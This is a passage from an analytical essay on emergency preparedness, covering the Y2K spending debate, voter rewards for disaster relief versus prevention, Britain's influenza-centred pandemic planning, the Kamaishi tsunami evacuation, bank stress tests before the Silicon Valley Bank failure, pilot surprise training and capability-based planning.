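| No real threat | 50 quiet | 50 quiet |
| Real threat, but luck prevents a disaster | 10 quiet | 10 quiet |
| Real threat that preparation can stop | 30 quiet | 30 disasters |
| Real threat too severe for the preparations | 10 disasters | 10 disasters |

Of the 90 prepared countries with a quiet outcome, 40 (44%) faced a real threat, so someone who started out thinking a threat was 50% likely would barely need to change her mind. Of the 60 unprepared countries with a quiet outcome, only 10 (17%) faced a real threat. A quiet outcome is therefore much stronger evidence against a threat in a country that did not prepare.

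Other evidence can also help show whether preparation was needed. After a levee holds, a river gauge shows how high the water rose, so engineers can work out what would have flooded without it. People can also look at places that the preparations missed, and sometimes they can set off the hazard safely in a test. All these kinds of evidence exist for the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, which thousands of organisations faced on the same night after very different amounts of preparation.

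### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers wrote years with two digits to save expensive storage, and many later programmers kept the habit, so their software could read 00 as 1900. In the late 1990s, people feared that banks, power supplies and air traffic control would fail together on 1 January 2000, and that each failure would cause others.

Estimates of worldwide spending on the Y2K problem run from $300 billion to $500 billion, although Thomas (2017) warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that they rest on little evidence. The United States spent about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The committee knew of hundreds of failures after the date change, but none had caused serious disruption. Some were comic, such as a $91,250 bill for a video that a customer had apparently kept for a century.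 The most serious in Thomas's account affected British hospitals, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further testing.

In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers soon after 1 January 2000, 63% said the Y2K problem had been mostly hype. The Australian economist John Quiggin had said much the same in newspaper articles before that date. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that most of the money was wasted, and that people could have known this by the middle of 1999. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to publicise the danger, expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year early. Nobody reported a critical system failure that year, so Quiggin thought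 the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. He recommended "fix on failure", repairing most systems only if they broke.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that had prepared little. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. American and Australian officials advised against travel to some of these countries and prepared to withdraw embassy staff. In effect, they had predicted disaster where preparation was poor, and it did not happen. The Senate committee admitted it was somewhat surprised. Many of America's 23 million small businesses had also done little, and few reported trouble.

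Thomas led the international Y2K work of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he had as much reason to defend the spending as Quiggin had to criticise it. His strongest evidence comes from tests run before 2000. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler closed an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. When they rolled over, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. A Swedish nuclear operator ran a similar test in 1998, and the reactor's computers shut it down. These tests show that the faults were real without a comparison to an unprepared country. But tests also showed that many devices were safe. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found date-related faults in only about three. Late in 1999, analysts lowered their estimate of the failure rate for chips built into equipment from 2–3% to 0.001%.

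Defenders of the spending also argue that countries that seemed unprepared were better prepared than they looked. Suppliers had corrected widely used products, and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. Some organisations postponed the problem by turning their clocks back, while others put on extra staff and worked by hand. Failures were also probably more common than official reports suggested. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, recorded no incidents with the international centre that coordinated the work, though reliable news services had reported some. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, thought many people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

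Quiggin replies that if late starters could borrow other countries' solutions, Australia should have done the same instead of spending A$12 billion. That objection is fair for Australia, but somebody had to develop the solutions first.

Spending figures from the international centre support part of each argument. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 per telephone line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38, with the number of lines serving as a rough measure of how much technology each country used. These figures leave out earlier years, when the United States had already spent heavily. The Senate's total of $100 billion comes to about $580 per line. Italy had therefore spent a good deal, but probably several times less than the United States for its size. Its quiet New Year suggests that a cheaper programme focused on critical systems would have been enough for a country that could use tools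 others had developed, but it does not show that the bug was harmless.

Quiggin accepts that organisations had to fix systems on which lives or essential services depended, so the disagreement is mostly about other systems. His policy of waiting for failures makes sense for a microwave oven or a payroll program, where someone will soon notice an error. It would have been dangerous in the hospital laboratories, whose computer kept producing believable but wrong results until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The evidence suggests that the threat was real in some systems and absent in many more, but nobody knows how much of the money went to each. The Australian government's 17-page report on its effort did not compare costs and benefits. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin finds in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

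Organisations may also have overspent because managers feared blame. A manager who left systems alone would have got little thanks for the savings, and could have faced a lawsuit if one failed. A manager who checked everything could say, if nothing failed, that the checks had worked. The preparedness paradox is real, but people who prepared too much can also use it as an excuse.

Y2K was easier to prepare for than most wild cards. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury, which had expected only mild effects, pointed out that firms knew exactly when the problem would come and could plan around it. Nobody knows when the next epidemic will start, so nobody can schedule extra staff for that date.

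### What voters reward

Politicians face nearly the opposite incentive from those managers, because voters tend to notice help after a disaster more than work done before it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It estimated that raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of a county's vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training, had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

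Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, over two election cycles was associated with a fall of about 0.105% in damage during the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later cycles, allowing for interest and for defences deteriorating over time, the figure rose to about $15.

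People often quote the $15 without its limits. Healy and Malhotra's margin of error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the one-cycle figure. The $15 is also an average, and if governments do the most useful projects first, the next dollar will achieve less. More importantly for risk registers, the researchers found no significant sign that spending on the response itself, such as training emergency workers, reduced damage. The benefit came from other measures, a category that includes flood defences. Damage here means losses of property and crops, so the result leaves open whether better training saves lives, but the $15 figure does not justify spending on plans and drills.

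The invisibility of prevented disasters also cannot fully explain how people voted. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. They gave no measurable credit for shared relief such as clearing debris, even though anyone could see it.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that the public does not care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Survey answers may not match votes, but the researchers found that local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. They also reinterpret a 2021 survey in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino tried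 to explain public opposition to preparedness spending. The typical respondent in that survey gave 48% of a $100 million disaster budget to preparedness.

The two sets of results are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear that a government has paid for it. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters have little chance to reward it. Publicising it would cost little, though Gilens and colleagues have not shown that doing so would win votes for real incumbents.

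### Mistaking luck for safety

People can also draw the wrong lesson when luck rather than preparation has spared them. In 2011 Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin published experiments on hurricanes in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Participants who learned that a house had escaped damage by chance in earlier storms were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who were not told this. The effect also appeared among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second experiment, near misses made people less willing to evacuate, even when the researchers gave them the probability of damage. The decisions were hypothetical, but participants had less reason than real homeowners to fool themselves.

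Surviving several storms can be good evidence that a house is strong, but a storm that missed the house should not count as one it withstood. It is therefore useful to ask what stopped a disaster and whether it would stop the next one. Thomas wants people to treat Y2K as a near miss of this kind and to change how they build software.

### How to judge a list

These problems make it unfair to judge a risk register only by which entries came true. Suppose officials correctly give each of 20 entries a 10% chance of happening within five years. They should expect two to happen. If departments then act on ten of the entries and halve their chances, the expected number falls to 1.5, and the original probabilities look a third too high even though they were correct when written. Officials who pool entries to check their probabilities should therefore record which precautions each one assumes and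 when departments add new ones. An entry that comes true doesn't prove the register was useful either, as Britain learned when a pandemic came after the risk had spent years near the top of its list.

Drills let officials measure preparedness without waiting for the event. They might set a standard, such as the number of hours a hospital may take to restore power to its wards, and then test the hospital without notice. Chrysler's test was similarly useful because its managers let the system fail while they could still repair it. However, drills cannot show how likely the event is, and staff may learn to pass the test without becoming better at anything else.

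Comparing prepared and unprepared places comes closer to measuring the benefit, provided they face similar events. Evaluators could do this with the British programme to strengthen Local Resilience Forums in five areas. They would need to record how all the forums perform now, because the five areas may have been better organised to begin with, and later compare how those five forums and the others handle storms of similar strength. Comparing whole countries by preparedness scores is harder, as COVID-19 showed.

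Organisations can sometimes test whether preparation is necessary by withholding it from a random sample. A company with 1,000 systems to check for the date bug, all of which could fail harmlessly, could have left 50 picked at random unrepaired. If none had failed, its managers would have had good reason to think that most of the other repairs were unnecessary. This would be reckless for a reactor or a blood test, but much preventive spending concerns things that can safely break.

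When an experiment is impossible, planners can at least write down beforehand what they expect to happen in places that do not prepare, and ask known sceptics to do the same. Quiggin recommends giving someone the formal job of arguing against the consensus, and evaluating preventive programmes after they end. Such evaluations would be much easier if both sides had agreed in advance on what evidence would count against their predictions.

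## Preparing for the named event and meeting a different one

Emergencies seldom match the entry on the list. To plan for something as vague as "pandemic", officials have to assume how fast the disease spreads, how many people it kills and whether anything can stop it. They know at first that these are assumptions, but after years of ordering supplies, training staff and writing guidance based on them, they may treat them as facts about the next emergency. They may then have no plan for a similar event that doesn't fit the assumptions, and people whom the scenario leaves out may feel safe.

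Wright and Goodwin point out that a detailed scenario almost never comes true. This would matter little if plans for one event also worked for similar events. Britain faced a similar event in 2020, when it had a plan for pandemic influenza but the pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

### Two scenarios for infectious disease

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, her first report as chair of the public inquiry into COVID-19, found that since 2005 officials had ranked pandemic influenza as Britain's most serious civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths.

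The national risk assessments contained only one other scenario for infectious disease in people, an "emerging infectious disease" that would cause a small outbreak. The health department based it on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, none of them in Britain. In the table, "ill" means people who would be harmed but survive.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: ill | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: ill |
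|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by June 2023. That was more than a thousand times the 2019 estimate for an emerging disease and a little over a quarter of the estimate for influenza. Officials had considered a larger disaster and a much smaller one, but had no plan for a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza.

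The gap between the two scenarios mattered because each came with its own response. SARS seldom spread from people without symptoms, so health workers could control it by finding patients and isolating them. The 2019 assessment therefore assumed that basic contact tracing would stop an emerging disease. For influenza, officials assumed that a new virus would spread whatever they did. Neither response included large-scale contact tracing, quarantine or border screening.

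The small scenario also gave firmer figures than the advice behind it supported. In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that an outbreak of a new respiratory disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its probability or impact. The department nevertheless used SARS as its only model, and the committee's caution had little effect on planning. The devolved governments then copied the method. Scottish officials replaced the British population figures with Scottish ones, Welsh officials relied on the British assessment, and Northern Ireland did not update its own between 2013 and 2020.

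The small scenario also brought false reassurance. From 2008 to 2019, the British assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans from two health agencies, dated 2003 and 2014, and the later one was for internal use. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports her later finding that all four governments responded too slowly in early 2020, partly because they relied on misleading assurances that the country was ready.

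Several government departments suggested to the inquiry that the pandemic had been a "black swan". Hallett disagreed, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. She accepted that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic threat, and experts across the Western world had said the same. It was therefore reasonable to put influenza first, but not to assume that any other new disease would cause only small outbreaks.

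### Coping with a disease or stopping its spread

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Its planning figures assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die without effective treatment. For a population of 67 million, that is about 837,500 deaths. Local planners were expected to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

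The strategy was based on the assumption that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. That is defensible for influenza, which passes from one person to the next in about three days and so leaves little time for tracing. But the health department also thought the strategy could be adapted to other respiratory diseases, which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". When they applied the plan to a different disease, they kept the assumption about containment.

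Hancock told the inquiry that this pessimism was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming an inherited doctrine, since he had been responsible for the strategy for about eighteen months before the pandemic. His argument is still a good one, because a plan for managing hundreds of thousands of deaths, with little thought of preventing them, would have been a poor plan for influenza too. If he is right, naming the wrong disease explains only part of the failure. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed with Hancock, but thought it was also sensible to plan for when all else had failed.

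The way officials wrote worst-case scenarios probably encouraged the mistake. They left countermeasures out of the pandemic figures because their effect would depend on the virus. This is a fair way to measure how dangerous a threat is, but a planner may read the number as the expected toll. Deirdre Hine warned of such misreadings in her 2010 review of the swine flu response. In 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised this twice more in 2014, and told Hallett that he had begun "to sound like a broken record".

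### From risk assessment to strategy

Hallett also found too little connection between the assessment of risks and the plans for dealing with them. She thinks officials should build whatever they would need to prevent or respond to a risk, and should also consider what the country can already do when they assess how large the risk is. A country that can test and trace on a large scale is in less danger from the same virus than one that cannot.

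Before the pandemic, British officials had not assessed the side effects of closing much of the economy, and output fell by 25% between February and April 2020. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for asking a whole population to stay at home for months. The pandemic's estimated cost to the British government exceeds £376 billion. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the 2011 pandemic strategy needed a "refresh", but they had not changed it by the time the pandemic arrived. Ministers then effectively abandoned the strategy instead of adapting it.

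A different strategy would have set out responses for a range of diseases. Hallett suggests considering diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% of the people who catch them. If half of Britain's population caught the disease, between about 3,350 and 3.35 million people would die. Closing schools for months might be excessive at one end of that range and far too little at the other, so ministers with one worst case had no guide to a proportionate response. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* cites the evidence of Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, who thought the government was slow at the start because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was, and not enough on what was likely to happen.

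There is reason to doubt that better scenarios alone would have been enough in 2020, though an inquiry cannot test this. Officials had already rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, but they did not complete the quarantine work it called for. The narrow scenario was one of several causes, along with lost staff, unclear responsibility and a strategy that nobody revised. It probably made the other failures easier to ignore, because it gave officials a reason to think they needed no separate preparation.

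### The government's reply

The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations, including that planning should not rest on a single scenario, but it kept the lead departments, which she had wanted to abolish for the largest emergencies.

Some of the changes began before her report. Officials put more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases into the 2022 risk assessment. The Cabinet Office says planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread, whereas the earlier pandemic scenario assumed influenza. Christopher Wormald, then the health department's top official, told the inquiry that the department had relied too much on plans and now thought more about flexible capabilities.

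The UK government reported in July 2025 that the Cabinet Office had written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with provisional thresholds at which it would take over the response. These thresholds could give officials the recognisable cue that a phrase like "global pandemic" lacks. The government was also starting a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to compare the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios.

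The register keeps one reasonable worst case for each risk until the review of the method is finished. So the government has widened the kinds of disease it considers more than the range of severity. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had asked it to widen both and to reassess the whole strategy at least every three years.

### Kamaishi and the edge of the hazard map

A hazard map also depicts a scenario. To draw a tsunami hazard map, engineers choose an earthquake or a past disaster, work out how far the water would reach, and shade that area. The edge of the shaded area looks exact, but a larger earthquake would flood land beyond it.

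In the Unosumai district of Kamaishi, a city on Japan's north-east coast, an elementary school and a junior high school stood outside the shaded area. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, nearly 600 pupils from the two schools left for a care home that served as their meeting point. They then moved to a higher site, and finally higher still. The tsunami flooded both schools and the care home. Of the almost 3,000 children who attended the city's elementary and junior high schools, five died, none while in their teachers' care. More than a thousand people died or went missing across the city.

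Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, had worked with the city's schools for several years. He showed pupils the hazard map and told them not to trust it, because the next tsunami could be larger than the one it was based on. He also taught them to do the best they could in the circumstances and to be the first to leave, so that others would follow. Katada later found that many of the adults who died in the district had lived outside the map's shaded area. They had apparently taken the map as a promise of safety.

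Newspapers and television programmes called the children's survival the "miracle of Kamaishi". The popular version oversimplifies what happened, often describing children who acted on their own initiative and rescued the adults. Later accounts give more credit to teachers who directed the evacuation, joint drills between the two schools, and a local resident who pointed out that the slope behind the first care home was collapsing. The word "miracle" also hurt bereaved families, and the city later stopped using it.

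Kamaishi's survival rate is also weaker evidence for Katada's lessons than it seems, because most children along the coast who were in school when the earthquake struck survived, including many he had not taught. Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki was an exception. It too stood outside the shaded area on its city's map, and teachers kept pupils in the playground for most of the time before the water came. Seventy-four of the 108 children died, along with ten staff. In 2018 a Japanese high court held that the authorities should have prepared the school for a tsunami despite the map.

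Drills can also create false confidence. In Unosumai, residents had practised evacuating to a nearby disaster prevention centre. The organisers had chosen it partly because older people could reach it easily, but it was not an official tsunami refuge. When the tsunami came, many people went there as they had rehearsed, and about 160 are thought to have died inside.

### Stress tests and rising interest rates

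Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests whether large banks could survive a crisis by describing an imaginary recession and calculating how much capital they would have left after it. In its 2022 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell to 0.75%. Falling rates made sense because central banks usually cut rates in a recession.

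In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates to control inflation, and a year later its main rate was above 4.5%. Higher rates reduce the value of bonds that banks already own, because buyers can get a better income from new ones. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80% of its face value when new bonds pay 4%. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it intended to hold until they matured, nearly as much as its capital. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They closed Signature Bank two days later and First Republic on 1 May.

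None of the three banks had taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, so passing a test with falling rates cannot have reassured their managers, although people often cite these failures as proof that the tests had the wrong scenario. Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly and was due to take its first test in 2024. Signature and First Republic fell outside the programme because neither had a parent holding company. Credit Suisse's American subsidiary had taken the test, but its Swiss parent, which needed an emergency takeover the same month, had lost its customers' confidence mostly for other reasons.

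Silicon Valley Bank's managers made a similar mistake. In April 2023 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review of the bank's failure. It found that the managers had removed protection against rising interest rates in 2022, partly because they were worried about profits if rates fell. When their own model showed too much risk from rising rates, the event that actually happened, they changed its assumptions to make the risk look smaller.

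A scenario with rising rates might not have exposed the danger either. Accounting rules let many banks leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital, and higher rates can increase the income from loans. The test would also have needed to include a run by depositors, since Silicon Valley Bank could probably have held its bonds to maturity if its customers had stayed.

The Federal Reserve had once used more varied scenarios, including one in 2015 that combined a weak economy with inflation and fast-rising interest rates. A 2018 law removed the requirement for this additional kind of scenario, and the Federal Reserve later dropped it. The main scenario for 2023, published a month before the failures, had rates falling back to almost zero. Only in 2024, after the failures, did the regulators add an exploratory analysis of the missing event, in which banks had to pay much more for deposits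 while interest rates rose.

### How pilots respond to unfamiliar versions of familiar events

The pandemic, the tsunami and the bank failures happened once each, so nobody can observe how the same people would have done with different preparation. In a flight simulator, researchers can put pilots through an emergency repeatedly and control the form it takes.

Airline pilots regularly rehearse a standard set of emergencies, and they usually know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three of them: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure during take-off. Each pilot faced each event both as it is presented in training and less predictably, as it might occur on a real flight.

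The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the events came unexpectedly. The same pilots took part in both conditions, so differences in talent cannot explain the result. The researchers concluded that routine training lets pilots practise the response but gives them little practice in recognising the event and choosing what to do. An official who knows the pandemic plan well is in a similar position when deciding whether a handful of odd illnesses is the start of a pandemic.

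*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether more varied and less predictable practice prepares pilots better for surprises. Twenty pilots flew a simulated aircraft of a type largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised responding to control problems in a predictable order with little variation. The other ten practised the same responses, but the problems varied more and were harder to anticipate. All twenty then faced a surprise scenario in which they had to apply what they had learned.

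The pilots with varied training took longer to identify the failures during practice, but in the surprise scenario they understood the problem better and performed better than the others. The researchers also ran control tests to check whether one group had simply become more used to surprises or to the aircraft's controls, and found no significant difference between the groups. Judging the training by how smoothly practice went would therefore have favoured the less useful kind. Similarly, a tabletop exercise in which everyone finds the right page of the plan may be less useful than one that goes less smoothly.

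The experiments were small, with ten pilots in a group, so a few unusually good or bad performances could change the size of the difference considerably. The surprise scenario also came soon after the practice, whereas a real emergency may come years later. Pilots act within seconds, alone or with one colleague, and can see their instruments react, while a government must coordinate hundreds of people over months with poor information. The experiments support varied practice for training people, but they do not show how well it works for institutions.

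### A wider range of scenarios

Defenders of listing can accept that these cases weigh against relying on one scenario. Hallett wanted officials to write several for each kind of emergency, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case. The pilots in Landman and colleagues' study also practised with specific imagined failures. If that practice gave them a general skill, as the surprise test suggests, a list of named events could supply practice material even if none of the events ever happened.

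Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her unit did not realistically have the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. This is a strong objection if every scenario needs its own plan, but a much weaker one if planners write one plan and test it against several variations. For example, organisers of a flu exercise could announce halfway through that people without symptoms are spreading the disease, or that the stockpiled antiviral drugs do not work. That would take a few more hours of preparation and would show which parts of the plan depend on an assumption that may be wrong.

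Variations on a scenario help only if they call for different responses. Regulators would have learned almost nothing about Silicon Valley Bank's problem from ten recessions of different depths if interest rates fell in all of them. For pandemics, planners could vary the disease's severity, its route of transmission and whether it spreads before symptoms appear. Two possibilities for each give eight combinations, and a committee could choose the three or four that would strain the plan most. People still have to think of the variations, and experts who share the same assumptions may miss the important one, as the British advisers on influenza did. Letting an outsider change the scenario without warning would make that less likely.

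Tetlock's forecasters became less accurate when they imagined more outcomes, but planners can use scenarios to find where a plan breaks without believing that any scenario is likely. A more serious limit is that varied practice may help only with related events. Landman and colleagues' pilots trained on control problems and then faced a different one, and there is little reason to expect the same practice to help them with a passenger's heart attack.

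## How all-hazards and capability-based planning work and how they have performed

Varied practice seems to help mainly with related emergencies, so planners also need a way to prepare for events that have little in common. All-hazards planning does this by starting from the tasks a disaster creates. A practical reason for this approach, given by Borell (2014) in *Manage everything or anything*, is that nobody could list every threat to a community, let alone prepare separately for each.

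FEMA's 1996 guide for state and local officials adopted the idea and listed eight functions that emergencies often or always require: direction and control, communications, warning, public information, evacuation, mass care, health and medical services, and resource management. A plan in this style has a basic section on who is in charge, an annex for each function, and short appendices for hazards that need something different. The evacuation annex might cover routes, buses and people who cannot drive, with an appendix on moving people away from a chlorine cloud.

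All-hazards planning settles how to organise a plan. Capability-based planning is a method for deciding what to buy, whom to train and how much is enough. It has six steps:

1. Planners choose scenarios that differ from one another, such as a flood, a chemical leak and an epidemic.
2. For each scenario, they write down the tasks that people would have to perform.
3. They compare the lists and group the tasks that recur into shared functions.
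4. They set a target for each function, usually from the scenario that would demand most of it.
5. They measure what they already have and subtract it from the target.
6. They spend their money on the gaps that matter most.

Suppose a county's worst flood would force 50,000 people to leave within a day, and the county has buses and drivers for 30,000, which leaves a gap of 20,000. If the county hires more buses, they will also be useful in a wildfire or after a chemical leak. The planners need not think that any of these events is likely, because they use the scenarios to identify tasks. *Strengthening National Preparedness*, a fact sheet on the American version of the method, describes its scenarios as "not intended to be exhaustive or predictive".

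### What sharing saves

Suppose a county faces six hazards, each requires ten functions, and preparing one function costs one unit of money. Six separate plans cost 6 × 10 = 60 units. Now suppose seven of the ten functions, including warning, communications and medical care, are the same for every hazard, and the other three are specific to each one. For an epidemic, those three might be testing, contact tracing and vaccination. For a flood, they might be levee repair, boat rescue and pumping out buildings. If the county pays for the shared functions only once, the total is 7 + 3 × 6 = 25 units.

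If an unlisted seventh hazard then arrives, such as a cloud of volcanic ash, the county has seven of its ten functions ready and must improvise only the other three. A county with six separate plans would have nothing written for volcanic ash, but its staff could borrow from those plans, so the real gap between the two counties is smaller than seven functions.

The saving depends on how much of the work the hazards share. If adapting each shared function to each hazard takes half a unit of work, adaptation adds 7 × 6 × ½ = 21 units and the total rises to 46. That is still less than 60, but the county has lost more than half of its saving, and it would have to adapt the shared functions for volcanic ash too. Real functions also overlap less neatly. Evacuation is vital in a flood or a chemical leak but useless in most epidemics. A county with seven of ten functions ready has not necessarily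 avoided 70% of the harm, because one of the missing three may be the one that saves the most lives.

### The military version

Emergency managers took capability-based planning from the armed forces. Paul Davis, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, set out the method for the Pentagon in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). He defined it as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities that suit a wide range of challenges, "while working within an economic framework". The economic limit matters because a planner with unlimited money could prepare for everything and would not need a method.

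Davis was arguing against point scenarios, his term for scenarios that fix the enemy, the warning time and the forces on each side. For nearly four decades American planners had sized their forces to meet one or two very large threats, assuming those forces could also handle anything smaller. Davis calls this a trick that worked reasonably well while the Soviet Union was challenging the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In the 1990s planners replaced the Soviet threat with a pair of wars against Iraq and North Korea, and exaggerated both enemies to justify the forces they wanted to plan for. They had begun treating an illustrative scenario as the war they would fight, much as British health officials did with influenza.

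Davis's own method still begins with a list of 15 scenarios, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states and an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. He calls these "name-level" scenarios because they give no details of the circumstances, and he thinks such a list has little analytical use beyond broadening the imagination. Petersen's one-sentence wild cards are name-level scenarios too.

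Planning becomes more useful when planners ask what several scenarios have in common. One shared need on Davis's list is to halt an invading army quickly. An army that meets little resistance covers 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so defenders who want to stop it within 100 kilometres have between one day and two and a half. Their headquarters and reconnaissance therefore have to work from almost the first day. Whether the invader is Iraqi or Russian, planners can measure progress by how long a headquarters takes to start functioning after a warning.

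Planners must then choose how to meet such targets. Davis illustrates this with invented scores out of ten for how well the forces would do against several goals. A $50 million package of small bombs raises the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2, while a $2 billion package of communications and reconnaissance equipment raises it to 7.0. The bombs add 0.24 points for every $10 million and the equipment adds 0.01. The overall score depends on how much weight a leader gives to each goal, so Davis recommends looking for purchases that rank high under many weightings.

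Davis wants planners to keep thinking about particular enemies. He points out that nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year, the defence budget at the time, on insurance against an abstract possibility, and that people need concrete cases to worry creatively. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise attributes the earlier failures more to using single scenarios than to using threats. Planners still use scenarios. According to IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, British defence planners keep a portfolio of them, which a committee reviews twice a year.

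### Fifteen American scenarios

In December 2003, President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set a national goal for preparedness against all hazards. The department used capability-based planning, starting from 15 National Planning Scenarios written by the White House's Homeland Security Council. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes the work.

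Twelve of the 15 scenarios were attacks. Four involved chemicals and four involved diseases or contaminated food, and the others were a nuclear bomb, a radioactive "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive and a cyber attack. The remaining three scenarios were a major earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials listed the tasks each scenario would require and removed duplicates, which left more than 1,600. They chose about 300 that were critical to saving lives or preventing serious damage, and grouped those into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue, evacuation and the mass distribution of medicines.

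Although the list was drawn mostly from terrorism, GAO found that 30 of the 36 resulting capabilities applied to every kind of emergency. Five of the other six concerned preventing attacks, which has no equivalent for earthquakes, and the sixth concerned protecting infrastructure from terrorists. Department officials estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks would arise in any scenario. An expert told GAO that the response at the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 had consisted of five familiar jobs: handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control.

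The 80% is a rough figure, because the amount of overlap depends on how broadly people describe a task. Borell explains that people find common features by using more abstract terms, such as "fruit" instead of "apple", and lose detail each time. "Protect rescue workers" is a task in both floods and epidemics, but it means life jackets in a flood and masks and gowns in an epidemic. Including four chemical attacks in a list of 15 scenarios would also raise the overlap, since they need much the same equipment.

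Fire chiefs and state officials instead asked why a planning list should include so many attacks but leave out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. The officials who made the list replied that they had left out events for which the country already had well-tested responses, and events whose demands one of the 15 scenarios already covered. They said they had more data and experience with natural disasters than with terrorism, and had chosen scenarios for their consequences, not their probability.

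That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for the first step, but it caused trouble at the sixth. GAO pointed out that nobody had considered the likelihood of the 15 events, so it was unclear how the department would decide which gaps to fund first. A capability needed only for a nuclear attack can have the same size gap as one needed for ten ordinary disasters a year. Planners can identify tasks without knowing probabilities, but they need at least rough estimates to spend sensibly.

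### After Hurricane Katrina

The GAO report came out in August 2005, a few weeks before Hurricane Katrina. Over four years the department had given states and cities $11.3 billion for emergency preparedness, mostly for terrorist attacks. The auditors had interviewed 69 local emergency services and officials in ten states, who wanted equipment and training they could also use in ordinary emergencies. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reports that some complained of rarely used equipment "rotting on the shelf". By then the department had agreed to let them spend more of the money on things useful in both terrorist attacks and ordinary emergencies.

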